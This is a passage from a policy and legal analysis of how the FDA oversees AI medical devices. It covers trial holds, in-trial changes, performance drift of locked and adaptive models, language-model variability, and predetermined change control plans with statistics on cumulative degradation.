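The other example, from 2014, shows how hard it can be to tell who stopped a trial. Cytori Therapeutics was treating heart failure with cells that a machine extracted from the patient's own fat, so the product was not purely a device. Three patients had suspected strokes or similar events. Clinical Leader (2014) reports that the FDA asked Cytori to place its trials on hold until it supplied more information. The company's statement, in BioSpace's *Cytori Therapeutics Inc Receives FDA Approval to Resume ATHENA Trial Enrollment*, says internal stopping rules halted enrolment in May after 31 patients, but the two accounts may both be true. Cytori reviewed its earlier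 trials, tested the product further and changed the protocol, and in October the FDA agreed to let it resume.

There is little public record of device holds. Unless an exemption is already public, the FDA doesn't disclose that it exists until it grants the device premarket approval, so it may never do so for a device that goes through the 510(k) route instead. The FDA can also conceal which trial a published warning letter is about. In its *Warning Letter* (2020) to Philip Kennedy, a doctor running a significant-risk study, it blacked out the study's name and exemption number. Investors learned of the EndoBarrier hold because GI Dynamics was a listed company.

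Clinical holds are better documented for drug trials than for device trials. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that the FDA's drug centre issued 380 holds in fiscal year 2022. No equivalent count seems to exist for devices, so nobody outside the agency can say whether it puts device trials on hold often or consistently.

### Changing a device during its trial

The rules for device trials allow changes more readily than the rest of device law, since one purpose of a trial is to find out what needs fixing. Section 520(g)(6), added in 1997, lets a sponsor make some "developmental changes" to a device without new approval. The change must respond to information gathered during the investigation and must not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. The sponsor decides whether a change qualifies, based on credible information such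 as test results, and must notify the FDA within five working days of making the change. Any larger change needs approval first.

The FDA's replies to 5-day notices can be brief. In *5-Day Notice (Device/Manufacturing Change) Review Complete* (2021), the FDA told Cynthia Powell, who had reported a change during a study of gene sequencing in newborns, that she had met the requirements and did not need to send anything more.

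The plan that a sponsor submits to the FDA for a significant-risk trial must describe every change to the device that the sponsor expects during the study. The drafters probably had physical changes in mind, such as a new catheter tip, but the same rule could cover a schedule for retraining a model.

### A model that runs silently beside normal care

Hospitals often test a program by running it on current patients while hiding its output from the doctors treating them. Suppose a hospital does this for six months with software that looks for lung tumours. Radiologists read the scans as usual, and the investigators later compare the radiologists' readings with the software's.

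This study probably falls under the exception for non-invasive diagnostic tests, because nobody makes a diagnosis from the software alone. The University of Kentucky applies that exception to AI in its advice to researchers, but suggests limits, such as using only existing data and images. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish work that gathers evidence without affecting patients from prospective studies that change their care, and argue that oversight should become stricter as a project moves toward the second.

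The FDA would have almost no basis for a hold, because it compares the risk of being in a study with the risk of staying out of it, and these patients receive the same care either way. A leak of their records could still harm them.

The software may mark a tumour that the radiologist missed. Most people would think that investigators who see the mark that afternoon should speak up. The standard for a hold doesn't help much here, because it concerns danger from the device and not a failure to act on what the device finds. If the investigators say nothing, the patient is no worse off than outside the study, so the device has created no unreasonable risk. The ethics board can decide in advance how to handle such cases, for example by requiring a second radiologist to check them promptly.

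A silent trial also can't show how doctors respond to the software. Once they see its output and rely on it, the exception may no longer apply, and a false reading can delay a patient's treatment.

### A model retrained halfway through

Suppose a sponsor is testing stroke software on 600 patients, with doctors acting on its alerts. After 300 patients, the sponsor finds that the software is missing strokes at the back of the brain, so it retrains the model on scans from the trial.

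The cautious course is to ask for approval before making the change, and the FDA would probably prefer it. The sponsor could argue that the retraining needs only a five-day notice, because it responds to information from the trial and changes only the software's parameters. The software still takes the same scans and produces the same kind of alert. But the parameters determine which patients it flags. The new version might catch more strokes at the back of the brain and miss more small bleeds, which makes it hard to call the change insignificant.

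If the sponsor had retrained the model on scans bought from another hospital, the change would not clearly respond to what the trial had found. The notice route would then be harder to justify, even though the risk to the next patient could be exactly the same.

Under the notice route, the sponsor must report the change and summarise the evidence for it. If the sponsor used the FDA's design procedures to assess the change, it must also state that its risk analysis found no new risks. But the notice can arrive up to five working days after investigators receive the new version. In that time, a busy stroke centre could use the new version on dozens of patients before the FDA is notified.

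An adaptive model that updated itself every night would strain this arrangement badly, because the sponsor could have to send ninety notices in ninety days. A sponsor would do better to describe the update method in the original plan, including limits on how much the model may change, and ask the FDA to approve that method.

If the retrained stroke software proved dangerous, the FDA could impose a hold. The sponsor could then propose restoring the old parameters, which would take minutes if it had kept a copy. A company with a faulty implant could not do this. The hold power therefore works better for changing software than one might expect, if someone is comparing the versions while the trial runs. The sponsor would still have to explain how it would analyse 300 patients on one version and 300 on another.

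### A small chance of grave harm

The EndoBarrier raised a difficulty that AI will raise too, because it seems to have helped patients on average but a few got dangerous infections. In a statement carried by Business Wire (2016), the company's chief executive said that the trial had shown clinically significant weight loss and lower blood sugar. Ford (2016), in *GI Dynamics misses safety, efficacy endpoints in Endobarrier trial*, reports that the device missed its targets for both safety and effectiveness. That is compatible with some average benefit, especially since the trial stopped early.

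The FDA has no formula for such cases. In its 2017 guidance, it asks sponsors to consider severity together with likelihood, and adds that some serious events may need safeguards at any stage of development even if they are rare. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough reason to refuse a trial. The agency also considers alternative treatments, and people with type 2 diabetes had many. That probably made a liver abscess harder to accept than it would have been in a disease without treatment.

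For diagnostic software, the grave harm is usually a missed diagnosis, which the guidance counts as a risk to the subject. Imagine a program that helps doctors find sepsis sooner and prevents 50 deaths among 10,000 patients, but wrongly indicates that two others don't have sepsis, and they die. Few people would call that an unreasonable risk overall. That judgment might change if both deaths were among patients with a rare blood disorder that the program handled badly. The sponsor could then exclude those patients and keep the benefit for everyone else. The guidance mentions narrowing the study population as one way to control risk.

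Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. If a harm strikes one patient in 5,000, a trial of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. A trial of that size with no cases would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the actual rate. A hold can protect subjects from harms common enough to appear in a trial, as the abscesses did, but rarer harms are mostly found only after the product is on sale.

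### How many AI devices go through such trials?

Probably few trials have needed an application to the FDA, since Lunde rarely found a registered trial and some of those may not have needed one. The FDA keeps exemptions confidential, so there is no public count.

Many makers test their software on stored data instead. A company can run its program on 1,000 old scans that doctors have already diagnosed and count the errors. This is cheap and quick, and the FDA would have little reason to impose a hold, because no patient's treatment depends on the result. The study may still need an ethics board's approval. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, which uses federal agencies' adopted term for AI, warns that FDA rules make no exception for de-identified data, even when researchers are only training a model.

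Even AI trials with living participants tend to be fairly safe. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) rates three of the 114 trials with available consent forms as high risk, 49 as medium and 62 as low. The scale is not the FDA's, and trials that publish their consent forms may be better run than most. Still, the figures suggest the hold matters mainly for a small group of AI products, such as those that control treatment directly. Most other AI products do not affect a patient's care until after authorisation.

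### Stopping a device already on the market

To stop the sale of a marketed device, the FDA has to use other parts of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

| Power | What the FDA must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory recall, section 518(e) | A reasonable probability that the device would cause serious adverse health consequences or death | The FDA first orders the company to stop distribution and offers a hearing |
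| Ban, section 516 | Substantial deception, or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury | If a new label could solve the problem, the maker must first get a chance to change it |
| Suspension of approval, section 515(e) | A reasonable probability that continued distribution would cause serious adverse health consequences or death | Premarket approval only; the FDA must offer a hearing |
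| Withdrawal of approval, section 515(e) | Among other grounds, that the device is unsafe or ineffective when used as labelled, or that the application contained a false statement of material fact | Premarket approval only; the FDA must offer a hearing |
| Seizure, section 304 | The device is adulterated or misbranded, for instance because it breaks manufacturing rules or is dangerous when used as labelled | The government must go to federal court |

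Few AI products have premarket approval, so the FDA can seldom act against them by suspending or withdrawing approval. It has no equally clear power to cancel a 510(k) clearance. It tried to cancel the clearance of a knee implant called Menaflex, but in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014) a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying devices.

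Device bans are slow and very rare. The FDA banned artificial hair fibres in 1983 and powdered medical gloves in 2016. In 2020 it banned electric shock devices for people who injure themselves or behave aggressively, but a court struck down that ban because the FDA had prohibited one use of a device that remained legal for others. Congress has since changed the law to allow bans on particular uses. This could matter for software with several functions, since the FDA might now ban a dangerous function and leave the rest on sale.

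Seizure works better for boxes in a warehouse than for a program on a company's servers, so a recall is more practical for software. In a recall, the company can often correct the product where it is instead of removing it. For software, that usually means an update. The FDA seldom has to order a recall, because most companies act first. Johnson & Johnson paused all US use of its Varipulse heart device while it investigated four neurovascular events, according to Medical Design & Development's *Johnson & Johnson Pauses AFib Device Rollout After Patients Suffer 'Neurovascular Events'*.

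The FDA needs stronger evidence to force a recall when a company refuses to conduct one than to halt a trial. The agency must find an unreasonable risk to the subjects before it imposes a hold, and investigators are already monitoring those subjects, who may number a few hundred. To order a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, often without any systematic record of what happened to the patients.

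## Does a device stay the same after authorisation?

The FDA usually has no systematic record of how patients fared after a device went on sale. That would matter less if the device stayed as it was when the FDA reviewed it, and the law is largely written as if it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA expects a device to "remain largely unchanged during its use".

This expectation contains three claims:

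- the product is unchanged, so hospitals are using the same software that the FDA reviewed;
- its performance is unchanged, so it catches as many cases and raises as few false alarms as it did in testing;
- the old evidence still holds, so if the maker releases a new version, studies of the previous one show how well the new one works.

For a scalpel, all three are close enough to true that nobody needs to separate them. For software, one can hold while another fails.

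| Kind of change | Same product? | Same performance? | Does the old evidence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker releases a new version | No | Better or worse | Only in part |
| The model updates itself | No | Can vary by week and by hospital | Only for the starting version |
| A locked model meets new patients or equipment | Yes | Often not | Only for the old conditions |
| Users change their behaviour because of the model | Yes | Often not | Only for the old behaviour |
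| A language model gets a new prompt or new documents | Depends on what counts as the product | Can vary from one answer to the next | Only for prompts and documents like those tested |

### New versions from the maker

When a maker retrains a program, the product changes, and legal rules on new submissions and change plans cover such changes. It is less clear how far the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one.

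Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. Versions 1 and 2 share a purpose but are different models. Version 1 was a regression, a weighted sum of facts about the patient, with fixed weights. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, combines many decision trees and learns from local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

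Their results differ too. Researchers often measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) recounts that, at one large academic centre, the original model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but still many false alarms.

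The studies covered different hospitals, so the difference between the scores isn't a clean measure of improvement. Still, anyone who judged version 2 by the old study would probably have been much too pessimistic. With another product, relying on an old study could just as easily make someone too optimistic.

If each hospital's copy is trained on that hospital's patients before use, the copies can differ from one another even if all of them are locked. Performance varied widely between institutions, and the validation study recommends that each hospital run its own check.

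Even retraining by the same method can produce a rather different model. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) repeatedly fitted one type of regression to a moving three-month window of a hospital's waiting-time data. Depending on the window, a patient's age or sex raised the predicted wait, lowered it or made no difference. The short window probably exaggerated these swings. But a maker that retrains its model every quarter, like the one in the earlier sepsis example, would use a window of about that length if it discarded older data.

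### Models that update themselves

An adaptive model is designed to change after authorisation. According to Price, the FDA had authorised no such models as of early 2026, unless one counts the iLet insulin program. The Congressional Research Service mentions no exception in its June account. Price also quotes the FDA's admission that its system "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies".

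The AI products on the market stay the same between releases largely because the FDA has authorised only products that do, so their stability is not evidence that medical software is stable by nature. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Chinese and Japanese authorities also tend to approve locked versions.

If the FDA did authorise adaptive models, it would have to deal with the two kinds of variation distinguished in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022). A model can change over time, and copies of it can become different from one another as each learns from its own hospital. A product that updated itself weekly in 200 hospitals could pass through 10,400 versions in a year, and a surveillance order for "the device" would have to cover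 all of them.

Makers could avoid the second problem with federated learning, in which the copies learn jointly while each hospital keeps its own data. All hospitals would then use the same version at any given time. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that many hospitals could not afford the computing equipment, and that a shared model may serve some groups of patients worse than a local one would.

### A locked model in a changing hospital

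Locking a model fixes its parameters, but the conditions in which it is used can still change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists many ways this can happen. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means. An update to the hospital's record software can redefine a variable without anyone telling the people who run the model. When sepsis brings higher payment than other diagnoses, doctors record it more often.

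Finlayson and colleagues' main example comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses were getting too many. One of them chaired the committee responsible. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, while the model still used the same signs as before.

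Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then looked at how widespread the problem was. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, and for 21% three weeks after. Part of this increase occurred because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. The drop in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to about 14%, but the number of alerts also grew by 43%.

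The alert counts show that a locked model's behaviour changed sharply within weeks. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many of the new patients were gravely ill. The finding is therefore somewhat weaker than the usual account, which Price repeats, that sepsis programs became dramatically worse in 2020.

A pandemic is also an extreme case. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested slower change by applying a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. The extra missed case is serious for that patient, but the decline is modest for a model at least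 seven years out of date.

Vela and colleagues tested how common such decline is. They paired four standard types of model with 32 sets of data and ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each pair. In each, they trained the model on one year of data, then tested it on data from some later date. They measured ageing as a ratio:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Here $MSE$ is the mean squared error of the predictions, $t_0$ is the date of training and $dT$ is the time since then. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. The researchers left out data with abrupt changes, and all the models predicted well at the start. They still found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

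The 91% figure is weak evidence about diagnostic software. Only four of the data sets came from hospitals, and those concerned delays before examinations. The rest covered flight delays, share prices and the weather. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) rightly warns against reading the figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse. Some of the models also stayed accurate for years. On one data set, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simple regression remained accurate throughout. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the change in the data. *Drift Happens* (2026) also compares several kinds of model, in three fields, and finds that performance declines as the gap between training and use widens.

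The most direct evidence on medical software is *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four programs in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

| Program | AUROC in validation | AUROC from month 6 | Calibration slope in validation | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
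| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares predicted risks with what actually happened. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. Kopanitsa also reports a calibration intercept for each program, which reflects whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. If the sepsis program's slope and intercept describe a single line, patients whose risk it put at 80% actually had a risk of about 63%. The program could still rank patients fairly well, but a hospital that sent a team whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed threshold would have sent it to the wrong number of patients.

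Calibration also failed earlier. In the first six months, the calibration slopes of the ward and sepsis programs dropped below 0.9, while their AUROC fell by only 0.01. Changes in patient demographics explained little of the decline. It was much more closely associated with missing inputs and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the program ran. A slower laboratory might therefore make a program less reliable even if the patients are the same.

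We can't tell from four programs in one organisation how often this happens elsewhere, and Kopanitsa did not name the products. The clinic program's fall in AUROC is small enough that it could be due to chance. Validation results also tend to overstate a model's performance, so some of the gap may have existed from the first day. But the other three programs kept declining after the first six months, which overstated validation results can't explain.

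Some devices fail before their surroundings have had much time to change. Price cites a study in which 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, often because the software malfunctioned, fitted badly into hospital routines or performed worse than it had in development. These devices may never have performed as the evidence suggested.

### Users who react to the model

A model can also change the conditions it is used in. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) points out that a new algorithm may alter medical practice, so that it then receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

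Epic's sepsis model may be especially likely to get worse as doctors come to rely on it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to recognise the doctors' suspicion. If doctors came to trust the model and waited for an alert before ordering tests, the orders that used to set off the alert would arrive later or not at all, and the model would perform worse.

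People can also learn to ignore a model. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis alerts in 2023. Most of the warnings would have helped nobody, even if the software had become no less accurate.

The best-known case of the opposite mistake, overreliance, is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Finlayson and colleagues cite it because radiologists who used it became worse at finding disease themselves.

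These reactions make it hard to judge a new version from the software alone. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) discuss a hypothetical alarm that the FDA had used as an example. After retraining, the alarm is as accurate as before but sounds 15 minutes earlier. Nurses who rush to the bed and find a patient who seems well may begin to distrust it, and it could then save fewer people than the old version did. Gerke and colleagues conclude that regulators should assess the whole system of software, staff and hospital routines, though they concede that no regulator can do this at present.

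In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA lists user behaviour and hospital workflow among the things that can affect an AI device in practice. It also acknowledges that the usual tests, on stored data or fixed benchmarks, "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

### Language models, prompts and documents

A language model can keep the same parameters and still give different answers from one hour to the next. Its output depends on the prompt, which includes the user's question, earlier messages and any instructions the maker has added. Price gives the example of a user who uploads several labelled images and tells the model to treat them as the standard. The images will then affect its later answers, although nobody has retrained it.

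Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. For example, an assistant that advises on antibiotics might draw on a hospital's own guidelines. If a pharmacist replaces one guideline, the advice may change even though the model has not. Whether the pharmacist has modified a medical device depends on whether the device is defined to include the guidelines. If it is defined as the model alone, it is unchanged, but knowing that doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust the advice.

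The FDA's term "locked" does not fit language models well. Under the agency's 2019 definition, which Gerke and colleagues cite, a locked algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, no matter how long it has been in use. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so one with frozen parameters can give different answers to the same question and would then not count as locked.

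Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a discussion paper from August 2026, in which the FDA notes that generative devices accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs and can evolve through changes to their models and prompts. The FDA had not authorised any generative device by September, so there is no record yet of how well an authorised one continues to perform in use. A test on 1,000 questions with one set of guidelines would be reasonable evidence of how a device would answer similar questions with the same guidelines, but weak evidence about anything else.

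### Are other medical technologies any more stable?

Price acknowledges in a footnote that AI seems unusually changeable partly because "we treat non-AI technologies as more stable than they really are", but leaves for later an argument that deserves fuller discussion.

A medical product can become less safe or less effective even if the product itself doesn't change. The duodenoscopes that spread infection were the same instruments in every hospital, but how dangerous they were depended on how well staff could clean them. Antibiotics become less effective as bacteria evolve, although the pills are identical. Formulas for predicting disease can also go out of date, whether or not they use AI. Finlayson and colleagues mention that statins, which lower cholesterol, made models of cardiovascular risk less accurate, and the same would happen to a printed risk chart.

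The assumption that a device stays fixed after authorisation was never quite true, and regulators have lived with that for decades. Software fits the assumption much less well, because makers can change a program everywhere it is used in an afternoon, and because a program that draws on dozens of items from a hospital's records can go wrong when any of them changes. Since ordinary devices also change, better evidence from everyday use would probably be worth having for them too.

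### Should models stay locked?

The main argument for locking a model is that an adaptive one might learn the wrong things after release. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a program that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. Researchers can look for such an error in a locked model before release, but an adaptive model could learn it later, when patients already depend on it. New learning could also overwrite old, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting", or an attacker could feed the model false data and corrupt all its later results.

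Doctors find it harder to decide how far to trust a program if it keeps changing. A locked version also helps investigators. If a patient dies, they can run the same version on the same data and see what it did.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, make the best-known case against relying on locking. They use "the update problem" to mean the choice between authorising only the submitted version and allowing it to learn. In the article's manuscript, they argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the central risks. Even when a model is locked, the mix of patients can shift, the link between symptoms and disease can change, and the model can be unstable, treating two similar patients very differently. They want regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and spend less effort on plans for future changes.

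The same researchers still see risks in adaptive models. In a press text reproduced in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warn that subtle updates to a model's parameters, which people often miss, can cause large and costly mistakes.

Locking also discourages makers from improving their products. Gerke and colleagues explain that a new submission takes money and effort, and that proposing an update signals that the current version is deficient. A company may therefore prefer to leave an ageing model alone. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) adds that a locked model with outdated training data could do more harm than an adaptive one.

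Makers could reduce this burden by building models that lose accuracy more slowly. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined older models with a limited amount of current data to define a range of plausible future models, then chose the one that performed best in the worst case. They tested the method on predictions of suicide risk, using Mass General Brigham records from 2005 to 2021 and records from Duke University's health system. Without retraining on later data, it was more stable than the alternatives through the pandemic and a change in diagnostic codes. The result covers only one task, and the researchers were testing their own method, but it weakens the argument that a model must keep learning to stay accurate.

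The evidence on drift does not settle the dispute. Kopanitsa showed that models left unchanged got worse, but excluded frequently retrained ones, so the study cannot show whether updates would have helped. Vela and colleagues found degradation in almost every case, but they still describe automatic retraining as risky and think it may be impossible for some tasks.

The FDA seems right to keep models that update themselves unsupervised off the market, at least where a mistake can kill. If the FDA could approve changes quickly enough, a maker could instead keep up with a changing hospital by releasing a tested, locked version every few months. This would capture much of the benefit of adaptation and leave a fixed product to examine.

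## Approving changes in advance

Frequent updates are practical only if the FDA doesn't have to review each one first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found that AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. The maker of the sepsis alert in the earlier example retrains its model every three months, so it would have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

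A change plan avoids this delay because the FDA reviews the changes before the maker makes them. But many small changes, each acceptable under the plan, can add up to a device that the FDA would have refused.

### When a change needs a new submission

A device maker with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before it makes a major change to the intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval: any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval, with some exceptions.

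The maker initially decides whether a change needs a submission to the FDA. It records smaller changes in its own files and, if the device has premarket approval, also reports them to the FDA periodically. Correcting a misspelt word on the screen would not need a submission, but retraining the program generally needs one if it changes how many cases the program detects.

### From the 2019 discussion paper to the current guidance

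In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a different approach for AI software. A maker would submit two documents with its device, one listing the changes it expected to make and the other explaining how it would control them. If the FDA accepted both, the maker could make those changes without further review. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, pointed out that the FDA's proposal included little detail about the tests an update would have to pass.

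Congress gave advance approval of device changes a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker no longer needs a supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with an authorised change plan. The device must keep its intended use and remain safe and effective if it has premarket approval, or substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has 510(k) clearance. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards, labelling and a duty to notify people if the device stops working as intended. According to FDA slides, the section covers all devices, not only software, and took effect without further regulations.

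The FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023. It published the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and the current edition (2025) in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can break the law.

### What a change plan contains

The plan begins with a list of intended changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. It suggests that suitable changes include retraining to improve performance, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients for whom the maker now has more data. The maker must also say how often it will update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

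The next part of the plan is a protocol for making and testing each change. It covers how the maker will collect data, what will trigger retraining, what an update must achieve and how users will learn about it. The maker must keep its test data away from the people developing the model. If an update fails the test, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

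In the last part, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately, then how one change might affect another, and finally the cumulative effect of making them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for unstable patients in intensive care. The alarm's plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, stays within a set margin of the original model's. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

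### More cameras, but not direct sale to patients

In another example, software analyses images of skin lesions to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The maker tested it with one camera. The change plan lets the maker add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, if the software performs well enough with them. The maker tests the software on two more phones, finds performance statistically equivalent to the original, updates the label and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

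The plan does not allow the software to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. It also does not allow the maker to sell a version directly to patients that tells them whether to see a dermatologist. The FDA explains that a patient version would introduce many risks not considered in the plan. For example, a patient who got a falsely reassuring result might never show the lesion to a doctor. Both versions could use the same algorithm, so the limit depends on the software's users as much as its function.

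Even a change on the list can require a new submission if the maker does not follow the protocol. In a third example, the maker of software for ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer, so it must make a new submission to the FDA. If it released the update without one, its device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker that wants to change the plan will usually need a new submission too.

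*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal for similar plans, argues that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee the changes they will need. This limits what a plan can cover, but a plan can sometimes specify how to respond to events that nobody predicted. A maker writing a plan in 2019 would not have listed a coronavirus pandemic, but could have listed retraining whenever the incoming data drifted beyond a certain point.

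### How many devices have a change plan

Few makers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Almarie and colleagues found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices).

If both counts were right, only 15 devices in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans. That is hard to believe, since the FDA had finalised its guidance just before 2025 began, so the two teams probably counted differently. By either count, most makers of AI devices still have to return to the FDA for every significant change.

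Public information about some of the plans is incomplete. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans had public information on all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told about updates. Almarie and colleagues found that 15 of the 28 plans they studied were for radiology devices, but did not record which changes the plans allowed.

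*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under a change plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears), and perform about as well as the previous version in subgroups of patients. Without the fixed targets, a series of updates could gradually make the device worse.

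### How small losses add up

Suppose a program catches 90% of cases and its plan allows each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. Five updates could lower its sensitivity to 80%, even if every update passes and every test result is correct. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the program would then miss 200 instead of 100.

A test on a limited number of patients cannot prove that two versions are exactly equal, so the maker has to show that the new one is not worse by more than some margin, such as 2 points. A narrow margin requires a lot of data. If both versions truly caught 90% of cases, a study with a separate group of patients for each would need roughly 2,800 cases of disease per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. Running both versions on the same patients would reduce the number to about 900 if they disagreed on 6% of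 cases.

Chance errors can also accumulate. Suppose a maker proposes ten updates that are all worse than the plan allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or about 40%. A maker that updated every three months would get there in two and a half years. The figure assumes that the errors are independent and that all ten updates are bad. If only two were, the chance would be about 10%.

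### What Feng, Emerson and Simon found

Statisticians knew of the first problem from drug trials and call it "bio-creep". A trial may accept a new drug that is slightly less effective than the current one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, the standard can sink. Feng and colleagues suspected that software would be more prone to bio-creep because software is so quick and easy to change.

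One study simulated a maker that kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared several policies for accepting them. Under most of the policies, an update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. A series of updates that each meet this rule can still make the program worse on both measures, even if the maker doesn't intend it. In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next proposal did the reverse. After two accepted updates, the program was 1.25 points worse on both.

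The table gives the program's final sensitivity in three of the simulations.

| Policy | Proposals gradually get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and recover | Maker retrains on a growing set of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
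| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all accepted versions, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

When proposals were getting worse, comparing each update only with the last version lowered sensitivity by about 7 points. Comparing updates with the original prevented most of that loss but did poorly in the second simulation, because once the program had improved, it could lose much of the gain and still look acceptable beside the original. Comparing updates with every accepted version did well in both simulations.

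That policy also limited the total risk of error. Feng and colleagues set a budget for the expected number of bad approvals within a certain period:

$$\sum_{t} \alpha_t \le \alpha$$

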